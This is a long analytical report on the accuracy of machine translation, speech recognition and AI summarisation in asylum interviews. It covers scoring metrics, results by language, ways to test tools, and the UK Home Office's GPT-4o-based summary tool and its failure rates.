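This evidence does not show that machines are worse than human interpreters, whose translations can also make consistent testimony look inconsistent. A woman who spoke Mam, a Mayan language, described a domestic abuse injury to a US judge. One interpreter translated the word she used as "heel" and a later one as "ankle". Mam has a single word for both, according to ArcaMax, but the judge saw an inconsistency.

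In a 2004 study of hearings at the asylum office in Graz, Austria, Sonja Pöllabauer found that human interpreters shortened and paraphrased what people said, added explanations and intervened when they thought it necessary. She read transcripts closely and did not calculate an error rate, so her results can't be compared with accuracy scores for interpreting software.

Medicine has better counts of interpreting errors. In 2012 Glenn Flores and colleagues published an analysis of 57 recorded visits by Spanish-speaking families to two children's emergency departments in Massachusetts, in which they found 1,884 errors. The proportion that could have affected treatment was 12 per cent with professional interpreters, 22 per cent with untrained ones and 20 per cent with no interpreter. Among professionals with at least 100 hours of training, it was 2 per cent. These figures do not apply directly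 to asylum interviews, which are longer and less predictable than emergency visits and often involve languages with fewer available interpreters than Spanish has in the United States. But the gap between trained and untrained interpreters probably exists there too, so "as good as a human" is not a meaningful standard for machine interpreting unless it specifies the human's level of training.

For rare languages, the choice is often between a poor interpreter and a long wait. The US government admits it struggles to find interpreters for some languages in screening interviews, and people feel pressed to go ahead in a more common one, according to the ACLU of Florida. The border agency's language plan prioritizes Spanish in training, according to the Center for American Progress. Respond Crisis Translation reports that a lawyer at the Florence Project, a legal aid group in Arizona, recalled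 a client who spoke Chuj, a Mayan language, but had her first interview in Spanish. The United States deported her, and she spent eight years appealing because of errors in the interview record.

*Deportation by Language* (Becker, 2026) examines US immigration court data from 2000 to mid-2025. Speakers of three Mayan languages, K'iche', K'anjob'al and Q'eqchi', lost 83, 86 and 87 per cent of their asylum cases, compared with 74 per cent for Spanish speakers and 58 per cent for all claimants. Bad interpreting may explain part of the gap, but it is not possible to tell how much from these data. Mam speakers lost only 50 per cent, which Becker attributes to geography. Many live near Oakland and have their cases heard in San Francisco, where judges refused 19 per cent of asylum claims in 2023, against 48 per cent nationally. If the court makes that much difference, denial rates are a poor measure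 of interpreting quality. The data also miss people whom officials wrongly recorded as Spanish speakers.

### Better than nothing?

Officials who use translation apps mostly defend them as a stopgap. Portugal told the European Migration Network that its officers use apps for first contacts when no interpreter is immediately available, and Slovenia uses an outdated handheld device in its detention centre on the same basis. Having no translation can leave people isolated. Carlos, the Brazilian detainee whose papers a translation app garbled, told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that for months he could not communicate with officials or other detainees. An imperfect translation now is more useful than a perfect one next week to someone who is in pain or does not know why he has been locked up.

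The argument that a machine interpreter is better than nothing holds only if the alternative really is nothing. Court, Downing and Elsner make this point in *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), a study of an emergency service in Ohio. The local 911 centre had added machine translation in 55 languages to its text-message line. Staff saw it as an extra, and voice callers could still get a human interpreter, but a local news report described texting as a replacement for interpreters. Court and colleagues argue that the press and the public tend to compare such tools with having no help, when the legal baseline is a qualified interpreter.

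They also visited the centre in September 2025 with two colleagues, who tried the service in their own languages. The Arabic version handled only Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages. The Nepali version required users to write in the Devanagari script, but local Nepali speakers nearly always text in Latin letters. Both languages were on the list of 55. The person texting received no notice that software was translating and could not see the translation.

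ICE's request for an app is the clearest sign that machine interpreting can go from a stopgap to standard practice, since the app was meant to replace a telephone service staffed by people. Once an agency has a tool that produces output in every language, it has less reason to pay for an interpreter or to postpone an interview until it finds one. US federal policy since 2025 has also supported this change by favouring English and encouraging machine translation. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that replacing interpreters with automated tools moves responsibility away from people.

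Interpreters are hardest to find for languages with few speakers in the host country, and many of those are low-resource languages, which the software also handles worst. For languages that it interprets well, such as Spanish and French, a telephone interpreter is usually available within minutes. Apps that listen for speech are useless to some people, such as the deaf man described in *Deaf Mongolian immigrant held by ICE in California for 4 months* (Fry, 2025), who spent more than four months in detention without an interpreter.

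So the case for machine interpreting is strong when the need is urgent and no one will rely on a record of the conversation. It is weak for an interview about the claim, because the alternative is usually a delay, and a wrong record can be worse than none, as the Chuj speaker's eight years of appeals suggest.

### How an interviewer can notice a failure

An official who has to use a machine can still catch some of its errors. The most useful check is to read each answer back through the device in the claimant's language and ask for corrections before moving on. If "I hid" has become "we hid", the claimant will hear "we" and can object. Read-back fails when one language makes a distinction that the other lacks. If the claimant's word for a father's brother becomes "uncle" in English, the software may translate it back to the right word, which hides the ambiguity, or to the wrong one, which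 raises a false alarm. A human interpreter on the telephone is a better check than the same software run in reverse, even if the call covers only dates, names, numbers and negatives.

Repeating a question in different words also helps, provided the answer needs more than a yes or no. Cruz-Zamora's "yes" fitted both the question the trooper meant and the app's translation of it. A claimant who misunderstands "What did the soldiers do next?" is less likely to give an answer that happens to fit than one who misunderstands "Did the soldiers come in?" The software handles short questions better, but breaking up a claimant's story to suit it can make the story less coherent, and officials assess coherence.

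Some signs need no knowledge of the language:

- The claimant talks for a minute and the device produces one line.
- The answer belongs to a different question, or the claimant keeps asking for the question again.
- A place name comes out as an ordinary word.
- The claimant switches to a second language, or looks puzzled at the synthetic voice.

Any of these is a reason to stop and find a human interpreter. An interpreter who can't follow what is being said can say so, whereas an app will usually produce a sentence anyway. A tired interviewer may also mistake an answer that doesn't fit the question for evasion, particularly if nobody has told either side how often the app makes errors.

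Errors that sound right will get past these safeguards, and the only remedy is a recording that a bilingual person can check later. It needs to include the claimant's own voice and the English output, with a note of the device and language setting. Data protection measures conflict with this. Belgium's rules for its handheld translators forbid recording and require staff to delete the conversation history, German states reported that their devices erase speech as soon as they have translated it, and ICE wanted an app that kept nothing. These measures keep people's words off company servers, but they also mean that any note an officer makes of the device's output may be the only surviving record of the conversation.

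## How accurate translation and speech recognition are in the languages claimants speak

ICE asked companies for a translation app that was 85 per cent accurate but did not define accuracy. Researchers define it in several ways, and a translation that changes the facts of an asylum claim can score well by most of those definitions.

### How researchers score translations

The simplest automatic scores measure how much a machine's translation overlaps with a person's translation of the same sentences, called the reference. One common score, chrF, compares short runs of letters. Precision (P) is the share of the machine's letter runs that also occur in the reference, and recall (R) is the share of the reference's runs that occur in the machine's version. The score is 100 × 5PR ÷ (4P + R), a formula that gives recall more weight than precision. A variant, chrF++, also counts matching words and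 pairs of words.

The chrF metric can score a mistranslation above a correct translation because it rewards similar spelling regardless of meaning. If the reference is "They did not arrest him", the translation "They did arrest him" reverses the meaning. But in a simplified version of chrF that counts only three-letter runs and ignores spaces, 12 of its 14 runs match the reference, which has 17 runs, so it scores 73. "They never arrested him" is correct, but only 7 of its 18 runs match, so it scores 41. The full chrF averages runs of one to six letters and has the same weakness.

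Learned scores such as COMET are meant to measure translation quality better. COMET is a neural network trained on translations that people had rated. It takes the original sentence, the machine's translation and a reference translation, and predicts the rating a person would give. A variant, COMETKiwi, doesn't use the reference.

In *Omnilingual MT*, a study from Meta, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) checked how well such scores agree with people. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when a score puts translations in the same order as human raters and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. On average, ChrF++ reached 0.41 and xCOMET, a recent version of COMET, reached 0.47. xCOMET reached 0.60 between two well-resourced languages but only 0.39 between two less-resourced ones. The team also read some of the cases where the scores and the raters disagreed. The automatic scores usually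 caught a translation that meant the opposite of the original, but they were much too lenient when one key word was wrong and the rest was right, as when a Swedish sentence about a cucumber was translated into English as one about a tomato. A wrong month or number in a claimant's statement is the same kind of error.

Two learned scores can also show gaps of very different sizes between the same languages. *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) reports scores for Google Translate's translations into English. Arabic scored 51.0 and Azerbaijani 33.2 on xCOMET, but they scored 89.2 and 88.1 on COMETKiwi. A buyer who saw only the COMETKiwi scores would think the tool almost equally good in both languages. Court and colleagues warn that people without long experience of these scores may take a high one to mean that the dangerous errors are gone.

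The best way to check a translation is to have bilingual people mark each error and grade its severity. In one widely used scheme, a minor error counts as one point and a major error as five. This is slow and expensive, and raters are scarce for the languages where they are most needed. The grades also reflect general translation quality, so a rater may call a date that is off by one year a minor error, although it would be material in an asylum claim.

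Automatic scores cannot safely replace human raters, even for comparing products. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) tested GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-7B. In Fongbe, a language of Benin, automatic scores ranked the systems exactly as native speakers did. In Hausa, which has tens of millions of speakers, the correlation between automatic and human rankings was only 0.5. Both results are rough because the study compared only four systems, but it recommends mandatory human evaluation in both languages.

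### What word error rate leaves out

Word error rate, the usual measure for speech recognition, counts harmless and material errors alike, so it can rank the worse of two programs higher. Suppose a claimant says "Four men took my uncle from our house in May". One program writes "Four men they took uncle from the house in May". It has added "they", left out "my" and replaced "our" with "the", which makes three errors in ten words, a rate of 30 per cent. Another writes "Forty men took my uncle from our house in May", a rate of 10 per cent. The second transcript has the lower error rate, but it gets the number of men wrong, which could lead to the claim being refused.

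Word error rate can exceed 100 per cent, because a program can add more words than the person spoke. Character error rate is calculated the same way, but with letters instead of words, and is usually much lower, so a buyer needs to know which one a vendor is quoting.

Both measures also assume that there is one correct way to write what a person said. Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026) object in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* that many languages have no settled spelling and that many people mix languages as they talk. In tonal languages such as Yoruba, a transcript can have the right letters but lose the pitch that distinguishes words.

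### Results by language

Spanish is a fair benchmark for what the technology can do. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), also from Meta, reports a word error rate of 8 per cent for its largest model on audiobooks in eight well-resourced languages, including Spanish. Alastruey and colleagues give an average chrF++ of about 65 for translation into English from languages with more than 50 million translated sentence pairs. For languages with between 40,000 and a million pairs, the average was 39 with Meta's best model for translating into English and 34 with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B. For languages with fewer than 40,000 pairs, the averages were 28 and 25 respectively.

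Pashto has the most detailed speech results of any language common among claimants. *Benchmarking Multilingual Speech Models on Pashto* (Rahman, 2026) tested ten general models on two public collections of sentences read aloud. Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, had word error rates of 90 to 297 per cent on the cleaner collection, depending on model size. It almost never wrote Pashto, and its best version produced text in the letters of Arabic, Dari or Urdu in at least 99 per cent of cases. Three other models, two from Meta's earlier projects and a small version of Omnilingual ASR, did write Pashto, with word error rates of 40 to 62 per cent.

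Rahman also tested five models that developers had trained further on Pashto. The best of them had error rates of 32 to 35 per cent. One had a published rate of 14 per cent on recordings like those it had learned from, but its rate was 35 per cent on a later release of the same collection and 59 per cent on the other collection. Another also had a published rate of 14 per cent, but Rahman measured 35 per cent. Its character error rate matched the published figure, so Rahman concluded that the figure had probably been mislabelled. Both were Rahman's own earlier models, which makes the correction more credible.

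These figures are all for read speech. Rahman says that in comparable languages spontaneous speech raises the error rate by 30 to 80 per cent, which would put the best Pashto models at 46 to 64 per cent. The one figure for natural speech fits this estimate. *Pashto Common Voice* (2026) cites an earlier test that found an error rate of 47.3 per cent, which fell to 41.2 per cent after the developers gave the model ten examples. Rahman did not test the largest Omnilingual ASR model, which may well do better.

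For Arabic, accuracy depends on the variety. In translation from Arabic into English, Google Translate, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 scored 51, 49 and 47 on xCOMET, close to their results for Bulgarian, an official EU language. But in *What Is in a WER?*, Hamed (2026) tested a version of Whisper trained specially on Sudanese Arabic and found a word error rate of 67 per cent. Some of those errors were alternative spellings. When Hamed accepted these as correct, the error rates of such models on unfamiliar recordings fell by 11 to 13 points but stayed above 50 per cent.

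Meta's translation study includes Tigrinya and some Mayan languages, but reports only average scores for the groups they belong to. Translation into English from five moderately difficult languages (Tigrinya, Oromo, Lingala, Burmese and Swahili) averaged 48 on chrF++, and 54 when the software could also look up similar sentences that people had already translated. Mam, Tzeltal and Yucatec Maya were among 20 of the hardest languages, which averaged 30, or 37 with both extra training and the look-up. Translation into a Mayan language can be far worse. When people rated translations from Spanish into Tzotzil, they gave most of them the lowest possible mark.

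An interview requires translation both into and out of the claimant's language, and quality can differ between the two. Across the directions that people rated on a scale from 1 to 5, Meta's model averaged 3.3 from less-resourced languages into better-resourced ones and 3.0 the other way. The strongest competing systems averaged 2.7 and 1.6 respectively. With such a system, a claimant might not understand a question, yet the official might still receive a passable translation of the answer.

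Several other languages have test sentences but no result that an asylum office could use. FLoRes, the standard collection for translation, covers Dari, Somali, Haitian Creole and the two largest Kurdish varieties, Kurmanji and Sorani. Alastruey and colleagues report their FLoRes results as averages over groups of languages, with no separate score for Dari. The nearest speech recognition figure for Somali is an average character error rate of 11.8 per cent over 92 Afroasiatic languages, a family that also includes Tigrinya and Arabic. That was the highest error rate among the 14 language groups in *Omnilingual ASR*. *Evaluating Cultural Awareness of LLMs for Haitian Creole* (2026) examines what models know about Haiti and does not test translation.

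Some languages seem to have no test of translation or speech recognition software. *Versteasch du mi?* (2026), a survey of Kurdish, finds that Southern Kurdish has about ten hours of recorded speech, no language models and no machine translation service. None of the major benchmarks it surveys includes Southern Kurdish or Laki, a closely related variety. Rohingya also seems to have no public test of current software. *A Breadth-First Catalog of Text Processing, Speech Processing and Multimodal Research* (2025) mentions it only in connection with papers from 2022 and 2023 on translation to and from Burmese.

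| Language | Task | Newest result | System | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, with seven other well-resourced languages | Speech, audiobooks | 8% word error rate | Omnilingual ASR, largest model | *Omnilingual ASR* |
| Pashto | Speech, read sentences | 32–35% word error rate | Two models trained further on Pashto | Rahman |
| Sudanese Arabic | Speech | 67% word error rate, partly spelling | Whisper, trained further | Hamed |
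| Spanish and other high-resource languages | Translation into English | chrF++ about 65 | Meta's OMT-LLaMA 8B | Alastruey and colleagues |
| Tigrinya, averaged with four others | Translation into English | chrF++ 48–54 | OMT-LLaMA 8B | Alastruey and colleagues |
| Mam, averaged with 19 others | Translation into English | chrF++ 30–37 | OMT-LLaMA 8B | Alastruey and colleagues |
| Dari, Somali, Haitian Creole, Kurmanji, Sorani | Translation | Only inside averages | Various | Alastruey and colleagues |
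| Southern Kurdish, Laki, Rohingya | Either | No public test found | None | |

The accuracy gap between languages has narrowed, because the tools have improved most in the languages they handled worst. On 81 languages that Whisper supports, its best version had an average character error rate of 22.6 per cent, compared with 5.6 per cent for the largest Omnilingual ASR model. On the eight well-resourced languages, the two models were about level, at 2.0 and 2.4 per cent. In translation, Alastruey and colleagues estimate that their model conveys the core meaning of most sentences from 440 languages into English, up from 221 for Meta's previous system, but that the number of languages with good translation stayed at around 130. They based these estimates on Bible verses and did not compare the newest general models from the large AI companies.

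### Why the gap persists

Translation software needs sentences that people have already translated, and for many languages the largest supply is scripture. Parts of the Bible exist in more than 2,000 languages, and the numbered verses make it easy to match one translation with another. Alastruey and colleagues train on the Bible and keep back the Gospel of John for testing. They acknowledge that the Bible's language is often old and formal and its subjects narrow. According to *Natural Language Processing for Tigrinya* (2025), most studies of Tigrinya translation have used fewer than 20,000 sentence pairs, and their error analyses often find mistranslations and omissions. A model trained mainly on the Bible has had little chance to learn a language's words for a checkpoint, a conscription notice or a smuggler.

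Government text can differ in subject from the text people want translated. Merx, Guterres Correia and colleagues (2024), in *Low-resource Machine Translation*, studied 100,000 requests to a translation service for Tetun, the most widely spoken language of Timor-Leste. Government and social issues featured in 83 per cent of the largest Tetun text collection. When people translated out of Tetun, nearly half of the text was about daily life and personal experience, which are also the main subjects of an asylum statement. Merx and colleagues cite earlier research in which accuracy depended more on whether the training text and the test text covered the same subjects than on the amount of training text.

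Shaw, Mee and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book*, gave large language models a grammar of Kanuri, a language spoken around Lake Chad, and asked them to translate health and humanitarian terms. The grammar improved the translations a little, but was not enough without translated example sentences.

Inconsistent spelling makes the little text available in a language less useful, because software may treat two spellings of a word as two words. It also distorts tests and can make software look worse than it is. In the Haitian Creole evaluation, models wrote the name of a fried pork dish as *griyo*, *griot* or *grio*, and the capital as *Potoprens* or Port-au-Prince, and small decisions about which spellings to accept changed the scores. In *REMORA* (2026), a speech recogniser had a word error rate of 77 per cent on mixed Hindi and English, largely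 because it wrote in Latin letters and the reference transcript was in Devanagari.

A single language label often covers varieties whose speakers struggle to understand each other. Alastruey and colleagues say that data for an Arabic dialect is sometimes labelled only "Arabic", and that their automatic scores did not penalise a system for answering in Modern Standard Arabic when they had asked for Egyptian. *Mizan* (2026), a test of large language models in Iraqi Arabic, notes that earlier Arabic tests left the dialect out. Two of the three models built for Arabic scored below a general model of the same size on the Iraqi part. Automatic dialect recognition is also more accurate for some Arabic dialects than others, as later evidence on DIAS shows. In Pashto, most volunteers who recorded sentences for the public collection left the dialect field blank, so Rahman's figures average over an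 unknown mixture of Kandahari, Peshawar and other speech.

The test sentences differ from the way claimants speak. The FLoRes sentences come from English-language news, travel and encyclopedia pages that translators put into the other languages. Of the 4,000 sentences in *Low-Resource English-Tigrinya MT* (2025), 1,500 are religious, 1,200 are from news, 800 are about health and 500 are from school textbooks. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some Pashto Wikipedia articles may also be translations from English. Translated text tends to follow the structure of the original, so it is probably easier to translate back than a story told by a farmer from Khost.

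Sound quality is the last cause, and the least studied for these languages. *REMORA*, which describes a voice-operated memory assistant, reports that background noise made recognition steadily worse, and that almost all the added errors were wrong words in place of right ones. In an interview transcript, such errors are harder to notice than gaps. *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026) reports a word error rate of 47.5 per cent for the top-ranked system for Bambara, which is widely spoken in Mali, and says its test gives little insight into phone recordings, background noise or speakers who switch into French. Frightened people also whisper, cry, break off and start again. Nobody seems to have published a test on distressed speakers of the languages in the table, so how much this adds to the error rate is unknown.

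### Why newer systems hide their errors better

Errors in older translation software were often easy to see. The software left words it didn't know in the original language, and when it lost the structure of a sentence it produced garbled English, as in the 2019 Google translation of an Urdu post about spankings. Large language models have learned to write good English from far more text than any translation system had. When the input is unclear, they fill the gaps with plausible words, so the translation can read well but mean something different from the original.

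In a hypothetical interview, an older system gets 20 answers wrong, but 15 of them read so badly that the official asks again. A newer system gets only six wrong, but five of them read well enough that the official doesn't notice. Both leave five undetected errors in the record, and the official has more confidence in the newer system's record. New software leaves fewer undetected errors only if its error rate falls faster than the share of errors that go unnoticed rises.

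*PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026) reports that the best version of Whisper, when left to identify the language itself, never recognised Pashto speech as Pashto and assigned it to neighbouring languages instead. If an app then translated that transcript, the official might get English sentences with no warning that the software had been working in the wrong language. Setting the language by hand is the simplest way to prevent this, but even then Whisper's error rate in Rahman's tests was about 90 per cent.

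A model may also add a detail that the speaker left open, such as a person's sex. *Misgendering and Assuming Gender in Machine Translation when Working with Low-Resource Languages* (Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2024) describes an experiment with GPT-3, an OpenAI model now several generations old. Researchers gave it 50 Bengali sentences saying that a person had a certain job, using a pronoun that does not show sex. GPT-3 used "he" for doctors and "she" for nurses in its English translations. Later tests found the same problem in Farsi, which is very close to Dari. Current models have more context to draw on and may do better, but a wrong pronoun still reads naturally in English.

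### From one answer to a whole interview

A tool that rarely makes errors in individual answers can still be likely to make one during a long interview. Suppose it makes a material error in 2 per cent of answers, and errors in different answers are independent. A 150-answer interview would then contain three material errors on average, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95 per cent.

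A tool that made a tenth as many errors, in 0.2 per cent of answers, would still have about a 26 per cent chance of making at least one in the interview. To bring that chance below 5 per cent, the error rate would have to be about 0.03 per cent, or one answer in 2,900. The same calculation applies to human interpreters. Not every material error will affect the decision, since the interviewer may notice it or the fact may turn out not to matter.

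The calculation assumes that errors fall at random, which they don't. If a tool makes no material errors for nine claimants in ten but gets 20 per cent of answers wrong for the tenth, who speaks a dialect it handles badly, the average error rate is still 2 per cent. But the tenth claimant's record contains about 30 wrong answers. An authority therefore needs a separate figure for each language and dialect.

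### How an authority can test a tool

No published benchmark gives a rate of material errors in asylum interviews, so an authority that wants one has to measure it itself. Vendors may not provide evaluation data. The emergency centre that Court and colleagues visited was already using translation software with the public but had received no evaluation data for it.

The test can be fairly simple. The authority collects answers containing facts on which a claim could depend, leaving out exchanges such as "Can you hear me?" It runs them through the tool, and bilingual reviewers check each one for changed facts. If they find no material error in about 300 answers, the authority can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true error rate is below 1 per cent. A tool with a true rate of 1 per cent would make no errors in 299 answers only about 5 times in 100 (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). More generally, if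 *n* answers contain no errors, the upper limit on the error rate at 95 per cent confidence is about 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

Passing the 300-answer test gives limited reassurance, because a tool that made errors in 1 per cent of answers would still have a 78 per cent chance of at least one error in a 150-answer interview. Bounding the rate below 0.2 per cent takes about 1,500 answers without an error. A small test also fails many good tools. One with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent would pass the 300-answer test only about 22 per cent of the time. If the reviewers find one error, the authority cannot discard the test and start again, but it can plan in advance for a larger sample, since one error in about 470 answers also bounds the rate below 1 per cent.

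The details of the sample decide whether the number means anything:

- The answers should come from many speakers. Three hundred answers from two people say little about anybody else, while five answers from each of 60 people say much more.
- The recordings should pass through the same phones, rooms and video links that officials use, and the test should cover the questions going into the claimant's language as well as the answers coming out.
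- Each language and dialect needs its own 300. If a tool makes 12 errors in 3,000 answers spread over ten languages, its overall rate is 0.4 per cent. If all 12 are in Tigrinya, the rate there is 4 per cent.
- Somebody should check that recordings and reference texts belong together. Hamed found that in one widely used copy of the Sudanese Arabic collection only 85 of 3,547 recordings had the right transcript.

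Two reviewers should judge each answer separately, with a third to settle disagreements, because people differ about whether "several men" for "a few men" changes a fact. Cunningham and colleagues argue that speakers from the affected communities should help decide which errors matter, and they propose an audit that sets out who evaluates, how to sample and how to resolve disputes. At three minutes an answer, two reviewers would need about 30 hours for each language or dialect. That is manageable for Arabic or Pashto. For Laki, it may be hard to find two qualified reviewers, and the search could take longer than the test, but an authority that cannot find them has no evidence that the tool works in that language.

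A few harder cases belong in a separate list, such as dates in the Afghan calendar, words for uncles and military ranks, and sentences with a single short negative. Including them in the main sample would inflate the error rate, but testing them separately shows which facts an official has to confirm in another way. Reviewing a sample of human interpreters' work by the same method would let the authority compare interpreters with the AI tools.

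An accuracy result applies only to the software version tested. Companies sometimes update translation services without telling customers, and an update that improves Spanish translation may make Somali translation worse. Court and colleagues recommend continually checking systems on the real material they handle and publishing the scores. To do this, an asylum office could send a random sample of recorded answers to reviewers every month and repeat the full test after each new version.

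## Transcribing and summarising asylum interviews

An asylum interview in Britain produces a written record in English, which a large language model now summarises. Either step can introduce errors, even if the interpreter made none.

### How an interview becomes a record

A British asylum interviewer normally types the questions and the interpreter's English version of the answers during the interview. The written record therefore contains the interpreter's wording, and only as much of it as the interviewer managed to type. The audio recording contains both languages, but checking a sentence against it requires finding the right passage and, to check what the claimant said, understanding the claimant's language.

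Speech recognition could take over the typing, as it already does in some EU states. It should transcribe an interpreter's English accurately if the video link is good. A transcript of the claimant's own speech would be more useful, because a bilingual reader could check the interpreter against it. In Pashto, however, at the error rates Rahman measured, most of the apparent interpreting errors would be false alarms.

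The record can also be incomplete because the interviewer cut answers short or missed important facts, and a summary can't restore what is missing. ICIBI found that more than half of British interviews ran past their two-hour slot in the six months to November 2025. Its inspectors read case files in which interviewers had asked claimants to limit their answers and had not properly explored important facts. The Home Office replied that since November 2024 interviewers have been able to take up to three hours. Even so, almost 18 per cent of the interviews completed between October 2024 and June 2025 needed a further interview, compared with 2 per cent at the time of the inspectorate's 2021 report.

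The written record matters more when staff change often. ICIBI put annual caseworker attrition at 42 per cent between April 2024 and May 2025, with caseworkers typically leaving after about 11 months in the job. About a quarter of the 252 caseworkers it surveyed said that in their unit the person who interviews a claimant only sometimes, rarely or never decides the claim.

### What the summary tool does

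The Home Office built its Asylum Case Summarisation tool with the company Methods Analytics, according to Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment*. The tool turns a finished interview transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more, into a short summary for the caseworker. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) says the tool is meant to help caseworkers get to know a case, or get back into one before writing the decision.

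No published government document names the model. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, based on a six-month investigation by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, identifies it as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The software sends the model the transcript and a prompt, which is a set of written instructions about what to produce. The model then generates new sentences, much as it would when translating.

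A simpler tool could copy the most important passages. It might leave something out or quote an answer without its context, but every sentence would come from the record. A model that writes its own sentences can also merge two arrests into one, or turn "they wanted to arrest me" into an arrest. What it keeps depends partly on the prompt, which the Home Office has refused to disclose.

The pilot version's summaries gave no references to the interview transcript. The designers left them out to keep the tool technically simpler, and the Home Office said it could revisit the choice. To add references, the model would have to attach a question number to each statement, and somebody would have to test those numbers, because a model can produce plausible but wrong ones. Without references, a caseworker who doubts one line of the summary may have to search 50 pages of transcript for its source,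 and some users said this was why they had saved very little time.

### The companion tool for country information

Asylum Policy Search answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in a claimant's country. It searches the Home Office's country reports and its replies to earlier research requests, then writes a short answer with references. Caseworkers have to open the full report before relying on the answer.

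The Home Office tried this tool between October and December 2024 with 50 users, who logged 270 cases, and a comparison group of 30, who logged 214. Users saved an average of 37 minutes a case, including 25 minutes while writing the decision. They judged that 82 per cent of their queries had produced enough information and references, but only 54 per cent of the 39 people who answered the survey said they would keep using the tool.

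All caseworkers had access to the tool by July 2025. When ICIBI surveyed them that summer, 95 of 252 had used it, and inspectors found its effectiveness and reliability varied. Of the 137 who gave a view on whether AI tools had helped their productivity, 55 agreed and 38 disagreed. The question covered every AI tool they had used, so the answers don't measure this one alone, but they are much less positive than a saving of 37 minutes would suggest. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that Anna Turley, the minister for border security and asylum, confirmed in August 2026 that the Home Office had stopped testing the tool, so nobody now routinely checks what it writes.

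Some staff have also used software that the Home Office doesn't allow for this work. ICIBI found evidence of ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot in decision letters and interviews, and 38 survey respondents said they had used AI tools other than the two official ones. Managers told inspectors that they had dealt with the cases. Neither pilot shows how accurate these other tools are when staff use them this way.

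### The 2024 pilot of the summary tool

The Home Office tested the summary tool in two asylum units, which it chose because they were available. The first phase ran for eight weeks in May and June 2024, with 60 caseworkers using the tool and a comparison group of 15 working without it. The second ran in the same units in September and October, with 45 users and 15 in the comparison group. Over both phases, the users logged 334 cases and the comparison group logged 95.

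Caseworkers reported that summaries cut the time they took to review a transcript by 23 minutes on average, or 32 per cent. That implies about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one.

Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it. They removed 9 per cent because of inaccurate or missing information, and those cases went ahead without a summary. All the pilot's other results therefore exclude the tool's worst summaries.

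The Home Office also reported that 23 per cent of users were not fully confident in the summaries. It doesn't say how many people that was, but only 26 answered the survey after the first phase, so the figure probably represents six caseworkers. (The second survey got six replies, and the Home Office set it aside.) In the first survey, 77 per cent said that a summary helped them understand a case quickly, and 42 per cent said that it contained the right amount of information.

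Reviewers then scored a sample of decisions from both groups with the department's usual quality test. Similar proportions passed, and the reviewers did not attribute any failure to the tool. The Home Office concluded that the tool had not affected the quality of decisions, but did not give the sample size. Only around half of British asylum decisions pass this test, so even if the reviewers had scored every logged case, a difference of up to about 11 percentage points between the groups could have been due to chance. The pilot can rule out a very large fall in quality, but it can't show that quality stayed the same.

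It also provides very little evidence about fairness between groups. Outcomes for the most common nationality did not differ significantly, and the Home Office acknowledged that the numbers were too small to test most other characteristics. Although the tool works from English, it may not treat all languages alike. An interpreter who struggles with a rare language is likely to produce more broken English, and a model asked to write a fluent summary may hide the places where the meaning was in doubt.

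### Checks since the rollout

The Home Office gave the summary tool to all its asylum caseworkers in April 2026. Specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July, passing 139 and failing 45. These figures come from a reply to a freedom of information request on the website WhatDoTheyKnow. Illingworth (2026) quotes the reply at length in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*.

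That leaves 19 without an outcome. Summaries that specialists flag go to a second review along with the failures, so these 19 may have been flagged. But 45 and 19 make 64, and there were only 56 second reviews. Eight summaries may still have been waiting for a second review, or some of the 19 may not have been flagged.

The failure rate is 45 out of 203, or 22 per cent. If the specialists picked the summaries at random, the standard error is √(0.222 × 0.778 ÷ 203), about 0.029, and the true rate probably lies between about 17 and 28 per cent (a 95 per cent range). If the pilot's 9 per cent came from roughly 334 summaries, the equivalent range is about 6 to 13 per cent. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference. The Home Office hasn't said how it selected the 203, and if it looked first at complicated cases, the rate for all summaries could be lower.

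In the second reviews, 30 of the 56 summaries failed again. Counting only those 30 gives a failure rate of 15 per cent, which is still above the pilot's. Nearly half of the summaries that one specialist had doubted passed the second review, so the specialists are either applying a loose standard or finding these summaries hard to judge.

| | Pilot, 2024 | Live use, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
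| Summaries checked | All, before any caseworker saw them | 203 |
| Judged unfit | 9% | 22% at first review, 15% after the second |
| Grounds | Inaccurate or missing information | Not useful for orientation, or a consistency score of 2 or below |
| Source | Home Office | Illingworth; Electronic Immigration Network |

The grounds for failure changed between the pilot and live use. In live use, a summary fails if specialists consider it useless as an introduction to the case, or if it scores 2 or below for consistency with the transcript. Relevance, another of the marking form's five criteria, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a bad score for relevance does not by itself fail a summary. A summary with a large gap might still fail, but only if the reviewer thinks the gap makes it useless as an introduction. A test that counted missing information directly, as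 the pilot did, would probably fail more than 22 per cent of summaries.

Open Rights Group estimates that the checks covered 0.3 per cent of summaries. It divided the 203 summaries checked by about 70,000, which is four months at 17,515 cases a month. That looks like too many cases, because it is more than the country's entire queue for a first decision at the end of 2025. If the tool produced 7,000 summaries, the share checked would be about 3 per cent. The precision of the 22 per cent figure would hardly change, because it depends on how many summaries the specialists read. The small number is a bigger problem for comparing groups, because 203 summaries spread over the many nationalities that claim asylum in Britain leave only a handful for most of them.

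Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If as few as 7,000 summaries went out and 22 per cent were unfit, caseworkers received about 1,500 bad ones. Some caseworkers must have noticed a fault without reporting it, and others presumably did not notice.

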